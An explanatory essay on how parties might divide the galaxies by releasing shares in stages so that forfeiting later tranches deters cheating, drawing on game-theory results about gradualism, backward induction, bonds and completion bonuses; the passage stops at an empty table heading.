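# Holding back part of the universe's resources to enforce an agreement on dividing them

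## Dividing cosmic resources when nobody can enforce the deal

Cosmic resources are the matter and energy beyond Earth, including the sunlight that misses it, the asteroids and other planets, and the stars of the Milky Way and other galaxies. A small literature covers how states, companies or other groups might divide these resources by agreement instead of racing for them. No court or police force has authority over the groups that would sign such an agreement, and a group that broke it might keep what it took for billions of years. One remedy is to release the shares in stages and give later shares only to groups that have kept the agreement so far. Economists have studied this approach in more ordinary settings.

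### What there is to divide

A probe leaving Earth could reach about 10 billion galaxies, each with around 100 billion stars, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought. The expansion of the universe carries more distant galaxies away too fast for any probe to catch. The minimum energy needed to accelerate 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light is less than the Sun emits in a minute, though launch losses and braking at the other end would increase the total, perhaps by a lot. At that speed, probes would reach the nearest ten star systems in about a decade and most of the reachable galaxies in 30 billion years.

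The probes need not carry people, only information and enough machinery to start building from local material. They might also copy themselves, which *Space governance*, a guide by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, compares to an acorn growing into an oak that drops more acorns. In that case, one early burst of launches could settle most of the places anyone will ever settle.

Some researchers treat dividing cosmic resources as a practical question because of what they expect from AI, though most governments still see it as science fiction. If AI systems and robots can do nearly all human work, factories can build more factories without human labour, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that industrial output could then double every few years or even every few months. Industry growing that fast would soon expand into space, where the Sun alone provides roughly a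 billion times the energy that reaches Earth.

It would also magnify small leads. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, gives the example of the United States growing by 150% a year and China by 100%, which would put the American economy ahead by a factor of nine within a decade. A lead like that could also decide who gets the galaxies. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) concludes from the physics of very fast probes that when two groups of the same species race for the universe under conditions of transparency, the group with more resources completely preempts the other.

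The essay *On owning galaxies* attacks the idea that people will one day exchange their shares in AI companies for moons and galaxies, and attributes it to a lack of imagination about how different the future will be. The objection has force against anyone who assumes that today's property rights will carry over, but less against a scheme that assumes a claim to a galaxy is worth only as much as the other claimants' reasons to respect it.

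### What the law settles

The legal starting point is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) publishes online. Article I allows every state to explore and use outer space freely and on an equal basis. Article II prohibits national appropriation by a claim of sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation" or in any other way, so no state may declare a galaxy, or half of all galaxies, to be its territory. Two governments that wanted to divide the galaxies would presumably have to word their deal as promises about where each will not send probes, and other states might still object that this amounts to appropriation.

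Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) points out that it is unclear which private uses of space resources would violate the treaty. The essay also remarks on the treaty's recurring phrase "the Moon and other celestial bodies", which names the Moon but leaves nearly everything of value under "other celestial bodies". Haqq-Misra's *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) considers the treaty's limit on territorial expansion, together with its requirement that states oversee non-governmental bodies, for settlements around other stars. A government may thus be responsible for a company's probe without owning the place the probe reaches.

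Later efforts have not filled the gap. The Moon Agreement of 1979 contained fairly demanding rules on natural resources, and the biggest space powers did not join it. A 2015 United States law provides for private property rights in space, and Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have passed laws to attract or protect space-mining companies. More than 40 countries have signed the American-led Artemis Accords, while China and Russia have set up a rival framework. Within the UN, a working group is drafting "initial recommended principles" for space resources and hopes for consensus by 2027, according to the record of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* (2026). Such principles would be welcome, but they would neither divide the resources nor make a division enforceable.

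Even where the Outer Space Treaty is clear, its 118 parties depend on one another's goodwill. Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) complain in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves* that it has no real means of enforcement and no way to settle disputes conclusively. In this opinion piece, the two astronomers still call the treaty the best option to date. But they expect its wording to favour whoever arrives first, since latecomers must avoid interfering with operations already under way.

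### Why a breach might go unpunished

Inside a country, a government enforces contracts and protects property, but nobody does this for great powers. They can still make arms control agreements, but no authority can force the parties to stay in them. Alexander cites the START and New START treaties on nuclear weapons, which held for decades until their suspension in 2023 and expiry in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years.

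Distance makes enforcement even harder. If an aggressor conquers an occupied galaxy, the neighbouring galaxies may need millions of years to learn of it and prepare a response, and each would rather strengthen its own defences than commit resources to a punitive expedition. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) makes this argument and therefore proposes sending an AI enforcer with each probe. Without some such measure, punishment is very unlikely to work once the parties have spread out.

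The victim probably could not take its property back, if the AI researcher Beren Millidge is right. In *War in space*, Wiblin explains Millidge's analysis of a war between two neighbouring galaxies, 2.5 million light-years apart, whose civilisations have both reached the limits of technology. Lasers would strike without warning, but the attacker would aim them using information 2.5 million years out of date, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive, so it would miss anything that had moved unpredictably. Projectiles near the speed of light could steer on the way in. But if they travelled at 90% of that speed, a defender who saw the launch would have up to 250,000 years' warning and would only need to nudge them off course. Invasion ships would fare worst because they would have to brake visibly for thousands of years.

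Wiblin concludes that whoever grabs a galaxy first likely keeps it. This is a thought experiment about machines that nobody has built, and it assumes the defender has had time to scatter its population across many moving habitats. A young settlement clustered around one star would be much easier to destroy, but if the victim's forces are far away, the settlement may have spread out by the time they arrive.

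The defender's advantage protects a thief just as well as a rightful owner, though people often cite it as good news because it makes wars of conquest unattractive. Since a settled region is very hard to take back, an agreement has to have most of its effect early, while the parties still share one solar system and can see and hurt each other. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that other countries are more likely to step in while they still can if a grab for resources would clearly be illegal.

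### Two parties and two halves

In the simplest version of the problem, two parties, A and B, agree to split the reachable galaxies equally, with about five billion each. A party can be a state, a company, a group or an AI system, as long as it has agreed to the division and is due a share. Each half counts as 100 units of value. Either party could gain more by sending probes into the other's half. This would be a violation, as would any other breach of the agreement.

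Suppose first that the whole division takes effect on a single day, with A and B each receiving their full 100 units. Assume, for illustration, that a party can then seize half as much as it has just received. A ends up with 100 units if it respects the boundary and 150 if it cheats. B owes A nothing more, so it has nothing to withhold in response, and it has little prospect of recovering the 50 units by force. The same is true in reverse if B cheats. If both cheat, each loses about as much as it gains, and both have spent resources on the race to seize territory. Yet A does better by cheating whatever B does. B can foresee this and may refuse to sign.

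Now A and B divide each half into ten portions of 10 units, called tranches, and release one to each party at every stage. Everything not yet released is the remainder. Nobody possesses these resources yet, so releasing a tranche means consenting to the settlement of a named region. The people or systems that together decide whether to consent are the holders, in this case A and B, who must both agree. If A commits a violation, B refuses its consent from then on, and A loses its claim on all later tranches, which is called forfeiture. A keeps what it has already settled, including any stolen regions.

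After the first release, A has 10 units and could seize 5 more. Doing so would cost it the 90 units still to come. Those 90 are worth less to A than 90 units in hand, because A may be impatient or may doubt that B will stick to the schedule. The discount factor, written δ, expresses this. It is the value today of one unit received one stage later, a number between 0 and 1. With δ at 0.9, the next tranche is worth 9 units today, the one after it 8.1, and all nine together about 55:

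10 × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹) ≈ 55

A would give up 55 units to gain 5. With δ at 0.2, the same nine tranches are worth only about 2.5 units, and A cheats at once. The compliance condition, that the discounted later tranches be worth at least as much as the gain from a violation now, is met only when A is patient.

So staging changes the choice without any outside authority. If A betrays B, B stops agreeing to further stages but takes nothing from A. The parties also risk less at the start. If B has completely misjudged A, B loses 5 units in the first betrayal instead of 50.

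There are three reasons to doubt this example. At the tenth stage there is nothing left to forfeit, so A faces the same choice as in the single handover, at a tenth of the scale. The two parties are also equals, whereas in Sandberg's race the stronger group takes everything. Finally, B's refusal to consent would matter little if B could not stop A from settling a region.

The most doubtful assumption is that a party can seize only half as much as it has just received. This would make sense if a party needed territory before it could build many probes, but Forethought's energy estimate is evidence against this. If a minute of sunlight is enough to launch a probe at every reachable galaxy, then a party with a modest foothold in the solar system could, on the first day, launch probes to seize B's tranches and the whole remainder, which was being held back to make it keep the agreement. Conditional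 release works only if the holders can withhold the resources, and for galaxies that would require some control over who launches what, long before any probe arrives.

### Three reasons to release in stages

Writers on space have proposed staged release before, though seldom for the reason just given. One motive is fairness to latecomers. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to letting the distribution of wealth when advanced AI arrives become a permanent distribution of galaxies. It argues that this would affect lifespan as well as luxury, because usable energy ultimately determines how long people can live. A person with one galaxy would die roughly a thousand times sooner than a person with a thousand. The post proposes allocating the first 1,000 light-years now and leaving each further 1,000-light-year shell to some future competition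 or civic process. It also reports that the space supplement to *AI 2040* suggests a similar scheme, with 10% of resources released now and another 10% after a century.

The same post argues that dividing resources in rounds also lets people fix a flawed rule before the next round, which they cannot do after a one-off award. *How to Make the Future Better* extends this idea to institutions in general, and recommends that major new laws expire after, say, 20 years unless people renew them. It cites as a precedent Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. The founders began with interim agreements, opened talks on definitive ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. Making the first agreements temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

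The third reason for staging is enforcement, the only one at issue here. The proposals for space are based mainly on fairness and the need to correct mistakes. The case for using staging to make parties keep their word comes from general theory about cooperation and contracts, and applying it to galaxies is an extrapolation.

A schedule designed for one purpose may not serve the others. Enforcement requires A to expect particular later tranches if it complies. If an open competition assigns every later tranche, and A has an even chance of winning each, A's expected loss from cheating falls from 55 units to about 28. Rules that anyone can rewrite between rounds have a similar effect, because A will discount a promise whose terms may change. Readers of the LessWrong post also worried that people might cheat by copying themselves to gain more entries in the later rounds. To include latecomers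 and still deter cheating, a designer could admit newcomers to each round but bar any party with a violation on its record.

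## Sizing the tranches so that cheating does not pay

The idea that parties can make a bargain enforce itself by dividing it into consecutive parts dates back at least to 1960. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, trace a version of it to the economist Thomas Schelling's book *The Strategy of Conflict*. In Schelling's example, two donors each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second has a reason to keep the money, and both know it, so the deal may never start. If they split the million into many small donations, each can find out whether the other will pay while risking only a small sum, and can stop as soon as the other stops.

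Donors will keep to the plan only if the donations still to come are worth more than any one of them could save by cheating today. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) gives an example with two rounds. In the first round, a player can gain 20 by betraying a friendly partner. In the second, the pair settle into either a friendly relationship worth 50 to each or a hostile one worth 20, and they expect the friendly one only if both behaved well in the first round. Cheating therefore gains a player 20 now but loses them 30 later, so anyone whose discount factor is above two-thirds does better by not cheating.

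The example works because once both players expect hostility, it is each one's best reply to the other. A threat is much weaker if its maker would rather not carry it out. B's threat to refuse consent after a violation could have this weakness, because A would presumably refuse in turn and B would lose its own later tranches too. A may guess that B will complain but keep consenting. Schelling saw a similar problem in foreign aid, where cutting off a country completely hurts both sides so much that the recipient may not believe the threat. He thought that a small cut for each small misuse of funds would be more credible. Holders could likewise withhold part of the next tranche for a minor breach and reserve full forfeiture for a major one. The calculations below assume that the breach is major and that the holders carry out their threat.

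### From two rounds to a whole schedule

Let x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on stand for the tranches that A expects, in order. A violation just after the first release gains A some multiple k of x₁. This multiple is the temptation ratio: what a party gains by a violation at some stage, divided by the tranche it has just received. A complies if

k × x₁ ≤ δx₂ + δ²x₃ + δ³x₄ + …

and the same inequality has to hold after every later release, with the list moved along by one. In the earlier example of the two halves, k was 0.5, and A weighed a gain of 5 units against a loss of 55.

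Ten equal tranches, as in that example, are easy to agree on, but the holders then keep back far more than they need at the start and far too little near the end. With δ at 0.9, the nine tranches outstanding after the first release deter a party with a k of up to 5.5. After the ninth release, the one remaining tranche deters only a party with a k of up to 0.9. A party with a k of 3 would comply after the sixth release and cheat after the seventh.

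It makes more sense to let the tranches shrink. Suppose each is r times the one before, with r below 1 so that the total is finite. The compliance condition becomes

k ≤ δr + (δr)² + (δr)³ + … = δr / (1 − δr)

which rearranges to

δr ≥ k / (1 + k)

The condition is the same at every stage, because what remains after each release is a scaled-down copy of what remained before. There is no last tranche, which for now avoids the problem that arises at the end of a finite schedule. The first tranche is 1 − r of the total, so the holders can release the most at the start by choosing the smallest r that the condition allows. With δ at 0.95, this gives the following schedules.

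| Temptation ratio k | Largest first tranche | Stages needed to release 95% | Value lost by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65% | 3 | 3% |
| 1 | 47% | 5 | 5% |
| 3 | 21% | 13 | 16% |
| 9 | 5% | 56 | 47% |

These schedules hold back only the minimum needed, so no other schedule that satisfies the condition at every stage can start with a larger tranche. The last column compares a party's discounted tranches with the value of receiving its whole share on the first day. The loss is k(1 − δ)/δ, which is proportional to the temptation, and it reaches 100% when k equals δ/(1 − δ), which is 19 here. Above that value no schedule works, however finely the holders divide the total, because the discounted value of what they still withhold would have to stay level or grow from one stage to the next, which is impossible with a finite stock of galaxies.

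Shortening the stages helps because a party that waits less discounts less. Halving each stage raises δ from 0.95 to about 0.975 and cuts the loss for a party with a k of 3 from 16% to 8%. But if the stages are so short that the next release comes before anyone notices a violation, the cheat collects an extra tranche, which raises the effective k.

### Cooperation that cannot go backwards

So far the only penalty for cheating has been the loss of later tranches. Lockwood and Thomas study why this might be the only penalty available, and what cooperation then looks like. They assume irreversibility, meaning that a player cannot take back a concession, though their main results still hold if taking it back is possible but very difficult. One of their examples is disarmament, since a state that has destroyed complex weapons may find them hard to rebuild. A settled galaxy is an extreme case of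 the same irreversibility.

In their model, two players simultaneously choose how far to cooperate in each of an endless series of periods. Each player's level of cooperation can rise or stay the same but never fall. Raising it harms the player who does so and benefits the other. So in any single period, each would prefer to do nothing while the other does a lot, although both gain if both cooperate. In the division of space, raising cooperation would mean consenting to the other party's next region.

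Because players cannot lower their levels of cooperation, the most a wronged player can do to punish a cheat is stop raising its own level. The players therefore cannot jump to full cooperation in the first period, because neither would have any further increases to withhold if the other cheated. They cannot plan a final increase for a later date either, because each player would do better by skipping its own final increase and still benefiting from the other's, with no later increases to lose. So if the players ever cooperate, their cooperation must keep rising toward a limit it never reaches. This pattern of cooperating in small steps is called gradualism.

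Many paths fit that description, and Lockwood and Thomas look for the best one on which the two players move in step. On this path, the compliance condition holds exactly at every stage, because any slack would leave room for a bigger step. Write π(own level, other's level) for a player's payoff in one period, and c₁, c₂, c₃ for the successive levels. The best path then satisfies

π(cₜ₋₁, cₜ) − π(cₜ, cₜ) = δ × [π(cₜ, cₜ₊₁) − π(cₜ, cₜ)]

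The left side is what a player saves by skipping the current step, and the right side is the discounted benefit of the other player's next step. A player on this path is always indifferent between cheating now and cheating one period later. This path is at least as high at every date as any other path the players would stick to.

In Lockwood and Thomas's worked example, each player's payoff is the other's level minus c²/2, where c is the player's own level. The players' joint payoff is highest when both are at a level of 1. When δ is 0.8, the equation simplifies so that each new level equals the first level plus the square of the current level divided by 1.6. Starting from 0.4, the players go to 0.5, then 0.556, then 0.593. They reach about 0.69 by the tenth period and tend towards 0.8, not 1. They cannot start any higher than 0.4. In the simulation, a path that starts at 0.4001 eventually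 climbs steeply and never settles, so the players could not sustain it. A path that starts at 0.399 can be sustained but levels off at 0.76, so starting 0.001 lower leaves the players 0.04 lower in the end.

The path stops short of 1 because one more joint step near the best level brings almost no net gain, while skipping it still saves a player a substantial cost. Lockwood and Thomas prove that this happens whenever payoffs are smooth, meaning that they have no kinks or jumps around the efficient level. Cooperation then converges to the point where the cost of a small step, divided by the benefit of the other player's matching step, equals δ. In the example, that ratio is c, so the limit is 0.8. Each player still ends up with a payoff close to 0.48 per period instead of 0.5, and the shortfall shrinks to zero as the players become more patient.

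The result changes if costs and benefits are linear up to the efficient level, and cooperation beyond that level only does harm. If the ratio of cost to benefit is below δ, cooperation converges to the efficient level, and each step is a fixed fraction of the one before. If the ratio is δ or higher, the players do not cooperate at all.

This linear path is the geometric schedule in other terms, with k equal to the cost of a step divided by the difference between its benefit and its cost. Suppose each of Schelling's donors values every dollar the Red Cross receives, from either donor, at 60 cents. Keeping back a dollar gains a donor 40 cents, while a round in which both give a dollar gains each 20 cents, so k is 2. With δ at 0.95, each can safely give about $298,000 in the first round, $209,000 in the second, and so on, with each donation about 70% of the last.

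In the linear case k stays constant, but in the smooth example it rises as cooperation deepens. At a cooperation level of 0.8, k reaches 4, which equals the ceiling δ/(1 − δ) when δ is 0.8.

The LessWrong critique of *AI 2040* gives one reason to think k would stay constant for galaxies, since a party that wants them for the sake of a longer life would not tire of them. But k could rise if a violation always brought the same prize, whatever the size of the latest tranche. As the tranches shrank, cheating would become relatively more attractive, and deterrence would fail once the discounted remainder was worth less than the prize.

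Governments cut tariffs step by step under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), even though they could reverse the cuts at any time, so irreversibility does not explain their caution. Lockwood and Thomas cite another explanation from other economists, that early cuts reduce the temptation to go back on later ones. For instance, when workers leave a protected industry, some lose the skills that made it worth protecting. Ideally, early tranches of space would also reduce the temptation to cheat, but they might well increase it, since a party with more territory can build more probes.

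These models also differ from a division of space in how a party can cheat. Schelling's donor cheats by withholding a donation, and Lockwood and Thomas's player cheats by skipping a step, so the most either can gain shrinks as the steps get smaller. A party to the division of space cheats by taking resources, and it may be able to take a great deal with only a small tranche. If one violation could capture the whole remainder, no schedule would meet the compliance condition, because the remainder is always worth more all at once than in discounted instalments.

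Some of the model's other assumptions matter less. Players who take turns instead of moving at the same time lose very little, at least in the linear case and when they are patient. An earlier version of Lockwood and Thomas's paper also lets players undo a small percentage of their past cooperation. A cheat can then gain more, by retreating as well as stalling, but can also be punished more harshly, and the second effect is larger when the percentage is small. By analogy, holders who could still cut off supplies to a young settlement might safely release more at each stage.

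Lockwood and Thomas also treat the two players as identical, which they acknowledge is a limitation. If A's k is 3 and B's is 1, a common schedule has to be slow enough to deter A from cheating, so B waits longer than its own temptation requires.

### Testing the AI 2040 timetable

The space supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario offered as a recommendation, not a prediction, includes a concrete timetable. According to the LessWrong critique, the supplement tentatively suggests releasing a tenth of the resources immediately, a second tenth after a century, a third tenth after a millennium, and so on. The timetable was probably never meant to deter cheating, because in a passage that Forethought quotes, the supplement suggests enforcing property rights by putting an AI enforcer on each probe.

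If "and so on" means ten equal tranches, with each date after the first century ten times as far off as the one before, the last tranche falls due in ten billion years. For this schedule, the table shows the largest k that the remainder can deter after each of the first four releases, at three discount rates. For comparison, the last column spaces the same ten tranches a century apart.

| Just after release | AI 2040 dates, 0.1% a year | AI 2040 dates, 0.01% a year | AI 2040 dates, no discounting | A century apart, 0.1% a year |
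|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.27 | 2.26 | 9 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 1.29 | 8 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.41 | 7 | 4.8 |
| 4 | practically 0 | 0.0001 | 6 | 4.3 |

At a discount rate of 0.1% a year, the schedule provides almost no deterrence by the third release. The next tranche is then 9,000 years away, and to deter cheating even when k is 1, it would have to be about 8,000 times as large as the third. A discount rate ten times lower delays this problem by only one release, because each wait is about ten times longer than the last. The remainder would strongly deter cheating for most of the schedule only if the parties did not discount at all.

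The timetable can also fail before the collapse. A party with a k of 1 seems to have enough to lose after the first release, since the remainder deters a k of up to 1.27. But it can foresee that nobody will have a good reason to comply after the second release, and that the deal will probably end there. It can therefore count only on the second tranche, which is worth 0.9 of the first in today's terms. That is less than it could gain by cheating, so it cheats straight away.

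How much this matters depends on what the discount rate represents. It is more natural to read it as doubt that the arrangement will last than as impatience. A party that simply cared 0.1% less about each successive year would have no interest in other galaxies, because even Andromeda is 2.5 million years away at the speed of light. But a perfectly patient party might see a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that the arrangement will collapse before its next tranche. At that risk, the arrangement has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand.

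No one knows what the risk would be in a world run with the help of advanced AI. Forethought suggests that backups, error correction and formally verified software (programs mathematically proven to behave as specified) may one day allow perfectly reliable enforcement. If so, the column without discounting would apply, but parties with such a reliable enforcer would have little need to withhold anything.

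The critique's own plan uses shells 1,000 light-years thick and gives no dates. If stars filled space evenly, the second shell would contain seven times as many stars as the first, and the third 19 times as many. Early tranches would then be tiny compared with later ones, which is excellent for deterrence.

But stars are not spread evenly through space. Beyond the edge of the Milky Way, the holders would have to work through more than two thousand nearly empty shells before reaching Andromeda. During that time, a violator would forfeit almost nothing unless it still cared about the galaxies beyond. For enforcement, the holders would do better to set the boundaries by how much each shell contains than by its thickness.

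### What waiting costs

Smaller tranches mean more stages and a longer wait, during which the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that about three galaxies are lost this way each year. Anything that leaves Earth today at the speed of light can eventually reach places that are now up to 16.5 billion light-years away, a region with about 20 billion galaxies. The radius of this region shrinks by roughly one light-year every year.

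Three galaxies a year is a large loss in absolute terms, but it is only one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies. A delay of a million years would put about 0.02% of them out of reach, 100 million years about 2%, a billion years about 20% and ten billion years about 80%. These percentages are nearly the same for any probe speed above 2% of the speed of light. They assume the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating.

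Ord concludes that there is no real cause to rush. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the speed of the probes, the chance of success or the quality of what people eventually build by even one part in five billion. The same reasoning favours staged release. With a k of 3, releasing 95% takes 13 stages. If each stage lasts a century, the thirteenth tranche comes 1,200 years after the first, by which time about one galaxy in four million has moved out of reach. Staging would make up for that loss if it raised the chance of the agreement holding by one in four million. On this timescale, the 16% that each party loses by waiting matters far more than cosmic expansion does.

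The expansion of the universe starts to matter when the schedule lasts hundreds of millions of years. The critique's plan would need about 16.5 million shells to cover the whole reachable region. At one shell a year, around 0.3% of the galaxies move out of reach before they are released. At one a century, the release takes more than a billion years, and a fifth or more of the galaxies are lost. These are the outermost galaxies, because the plan releases them last.

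The order of release therefore matters a lot on a very long schedule. If the holders followed the *AI 2040* dates and started with the nearest galaxies, they would lose the last two tranches, or 20% of the total. If every tranche were a wedge of sky containing both near and far galaxies, they would lose about 10%. If they started with the farthest galaxies, they would lose nothing, because after ten billion years only the nearest tenth would be left to release, and the nearest fifth would still be within reach.

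But the farthest galaxies would make a poor first tranche. Ord calculates that even at the speed of light, probes would take 60 billion years to reach the nearest 90% of reachable galaxies, and the first tranche would be the 10% beyond those. Meanwhile, the galaxies held back would be the closest to home, which a violator could reach soonest.

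## Handling the last tranche

Once a party has received the last tranche of a finite schedule, it has nothing left to forfeit. In the example of the two halves, A can still take 5 units from B after the tenth release, so it cheats, and B does the same to A.

Losing one tranche in ten to cheating would be tolerable, but because the parties can foresee it, the threat that deters cheating after earlier releases fails too. When B decides whether to consent to the tenth release, it already knows that A will cheat afterwards. B will therefore consent if it still expects to gain, because it gets a tranche of its own, and refuse if it expects to lose, whether or not A has cheated before. Since A's conduct after the ninth release has no effect on the tenth, A may as well cheat after the ninth too. B can foresee that as well, and the same reasoning applies to the eighth release, the seventh and so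 on, back to the first, so A never risked losing the 55 units that seemed to keep it honest at the start.

### What the unravelling depends on

Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction and usually illustrate it with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, whenever a single round of a game has only one Nash equilibrium and the players repeat the game a fixed number of times, the only credible outcome is that equilibrium in every round.

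The argument depends crucially on the parties knowing which stage is the last and on that stage having only one stable outcome, whatever happened before. They must also know each other's payoffs and expect each other to reason backward from that stage. The threat fails even when the parties don't discount the future at all (δ = 1).

The argument also takes for granted that a player can plan to defect in the last round and behave well until then. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) drops this assumption. In its model, a player follows one rule, to cooperate until somebody defects and then defect for ever, with the same probability in every round. A player who becomes less reliable in the last round thus becomes less reliable in all of them. Full cooperation over H rounds then holds if

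(H − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R)

where R is a player's payoff when both cooperate, P its payoff when both defect, and T its payoff for defecting against a cooperator. If these are 3, 1 and 5, three rounds are enough. But most states and companies could easily plan nine good stages and a bad tenth. This way out is open only to a party that can show the others that it has bound itself to one rule throughout.

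### Keeping something at stake at the end

Most of the other remedies share a structure, according to Benoît and Krishna's *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (1998), which treats a repeated game as a run of ordinary rounds followed by an "end-game". If the end-game has several possible outcomes, and the players can make the outcome depend on earlier conduct, they can discipline each other in the last ordinary rounds. That stops the unravelling, and punishments within the game can then deter cheating in the earlier rounds.

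The shrinking schedules of the last section, like the ever smaller steps in Lockwood and Thomas's model, avoid the problem by never ending. But at some point the tranches would be too small for anyone to care about, even if the parties went on to divide the output of a star. If a party's share is five billion galaxies, k is 3 and δ is 0.95, a tranche is smaller than one galaxy by about the 90th stage and smaller than one star by about the 200th.

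An endless game is not enough either. In one of Benoît and Krishna's examples, cooperation is worth 2 a round to each player, while the chance of another round gradually falls towards one half. If a lone defector gets 4, cooperation can survive. If the defector gets 5, cooperation never starts, however slowly that chance falls. In the terms used here, k is 1 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, and the ceiling δ/(1 − δ) is 1 when δ is one half.

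Holders could also try to keep the end date uncertain, so that another release is always possible. A constant chance of continuing has the same effect as a discount factor. But this fails if the parties know a latest possible date. If the resources must run out by stage 50, the threat fails at that stage, and therefore at each earlier one. A chance of continuing that falls gradually to zero causes similar trouble. Bernheim and Dasgupta, whose results Benoît and Krishna extend, found that cooperation can survive such a decline if it is slow and the players can vary their conduct by small degrees, but not if there are finitely many possible actions and one equilibrium per round. Parties who can count the remaining galaxies will know roughly when the releases must stop, so I would not expect an uncertain date to do much for a division of space.

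Cooperation can survive a known end if the last stage has more than one equilibrium. In *Finitely Repeated Games*, Benoit and Krishna (1985) proved that, if the game is long enough and some weak conditions hold, players can come close to any feasible average payoff that gives each of them at least what it could secure alone. The main condition is that each player prefers one equilibrium of the single round to another, so that the better one can serve as a reward. Myerson's two-round example, with its friendly and hostile second rounds, works this way.

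The division of space may meet this condition by accident. A and B must both consent to a release. If A expects B to refuse, A's answer makes no difference, so mutual refusal and mutual consent are both equilibria. Suppose they consent to the tenth release only if neither has cheated before it. Both will cheat after that release, but if the thefts roughly cancel out, the tenth tranche is still worth nearly 10 units to each. With δ at 0.9, a party that cheats after the ninth release gains 5 units and loses about 9. The threat of refusal then deters cheating at every stage but the last, and the parties lose only what they spend fighting over the final tranche.

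But mutual refusal has the same weakness as B's threat to withhold consent, because both parties would gain by agreeing to forgive a violation. In *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, Benoit and Krishna (1993) recognised that this possibility can undermine the equilibria of finite games.

Punishment works better if the victim profits from it. In a "game of division" from Benoît and Krishna's 1998 paper, two players make small deposits in a joint account, which grows to 8 by the end of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each then announces how to split the money, and they receive it only if they agree. They can settle on 4 each if both have cooperated, or on 8 for the victim and nothing for a defector. Defecting in the last round would therefore gain a player 3 but lose it 4. Each split uses up the whole account, so the victim has no reason to renegotiate. Holders could copy this by promising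 a violator's share of the last tranche to the party it wronged.

Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson (1982) showed that a little doubt can also sustain cooperation. If B thinks there is a small chance that A is the type of party that keeps its word until someone else breaks theirs, even a purely calculating A has reason to behave like that type for most of the schedule, because an early violation would reveal that it isn't. In Benoît and Krishna's version, the doubt need only concern the final rounds, so they describe it as allowing for "senility" instead of irrationality. The smaller the doubt, the more rounds it takes to outweigh the temptation to break the agreement. Using early tranches to learn whom to trust could undermine this remedy, since parties that learned they were both perfectly calculating would have no doubt left to restrain them.

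A more direct solution is to make every party post a bond. In *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026), each player pays a deposit to a neutral intermediary in every period. Players who keep to the agreement get their money back at the end, and the first to deviate loses it. Paying is voluntary, but refusing counts as deviating. Even if the deposits earn no interest, the present value of the cost of many small payments stays limited, while the sum at stake grows until it outweighs the temptation to deviate at the end. In the prisoner's dilemma, two or three periods can be enough.

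The players do not have to commit to anything, but the intermediary must observe their conduct, hold the deposits and honour the refund rule. Parties dividing up space would struggle to find such an intermediary, and one strong enough to hold galaxies as a deposit could probably enforce the agreement directly.

### Why a completion bonus is not enough

A bonus for reaching the end is simpler than a deposit. Economists have studied it in games where people build something step by step, such as a bridge, and benefit only when it is finished. Georgiadis and Powell (2019) credit Admati and Perry (1991) and Marx and Matthews (2000) with early work on such games. The last contributor has a reason to contribute even though nobody will do so afterwards, because finishing the project brings the bonus. The contributor before them can foresee this, and so has a reason to contribute too.

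In *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project*, Marx and Matthews model players who can give any amount in any period before a deadline but see only the total given so far. If the deadline is distant, the players have similar preferences, and they are patient or can contribute often, then in some equilibria they essentially complete the project. The model can include a jump in benefits at completion. Without that jump, spreading the contributions over a fixed number of rounds achieves no more than a single round would.

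The bonus can be small. Benoît and Krishna suggest that the gold watch some companies give retiring employees may be an example. It is worth very little compared with a lifetime's wages, but it only has to outweigh the temptations of the last few months.

A party that has received its last tranche can still invade its neighbour, whether the next day or a million years later, whereas a contributor to a bridge can no longer cheat by withholding money once the bridge is finished. A lump sum on completion, or the return of a deposit, would protect the agreement only until it was paid. To protect the last tranche, the parties need a benefit that continues after the division and that a violator loses whenever it cheats.

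### Working back from a lasting benefit

Write L for the value of this lasting benefit, and leave out discounting for now. After the last release, a party gains k times the last tranche by cheating and loses L, so the last tranche can be at most L/k. One stage earlier, the party has both that tranche and the benefit to look forward to, which together are worth L(1 + 1/k). The tranche released at that stage can be at most 1/k times this amount. Each further step back multiplies the stake by 1 + 1/k again, so n stages support a total of

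L × (1 + 1/k)ⁿ

with L itself included.

If k is 1 and L is 1, the last tranche can be 1, the one before it 2, and the earlier ones 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. After the first release, a party could seize 64, but it would lose the later tranches (32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1) and the lasting benefit of 1, which also total 64. The gain and loss are equal at every later stage too. The tranches and the benefit total 128, so a benefit worth under 1% of the total is enough to enforce the whole division. If k is 3, a similar total needs about 17 stages. The table also shows how many stages are needed for a benefit worth one galaxy to be enough for a party whose total stake is five billion galaxies.

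| Temptation ratio k | First tranche, share of total | Stages until L is under 1% of total | Stages until L is under one galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
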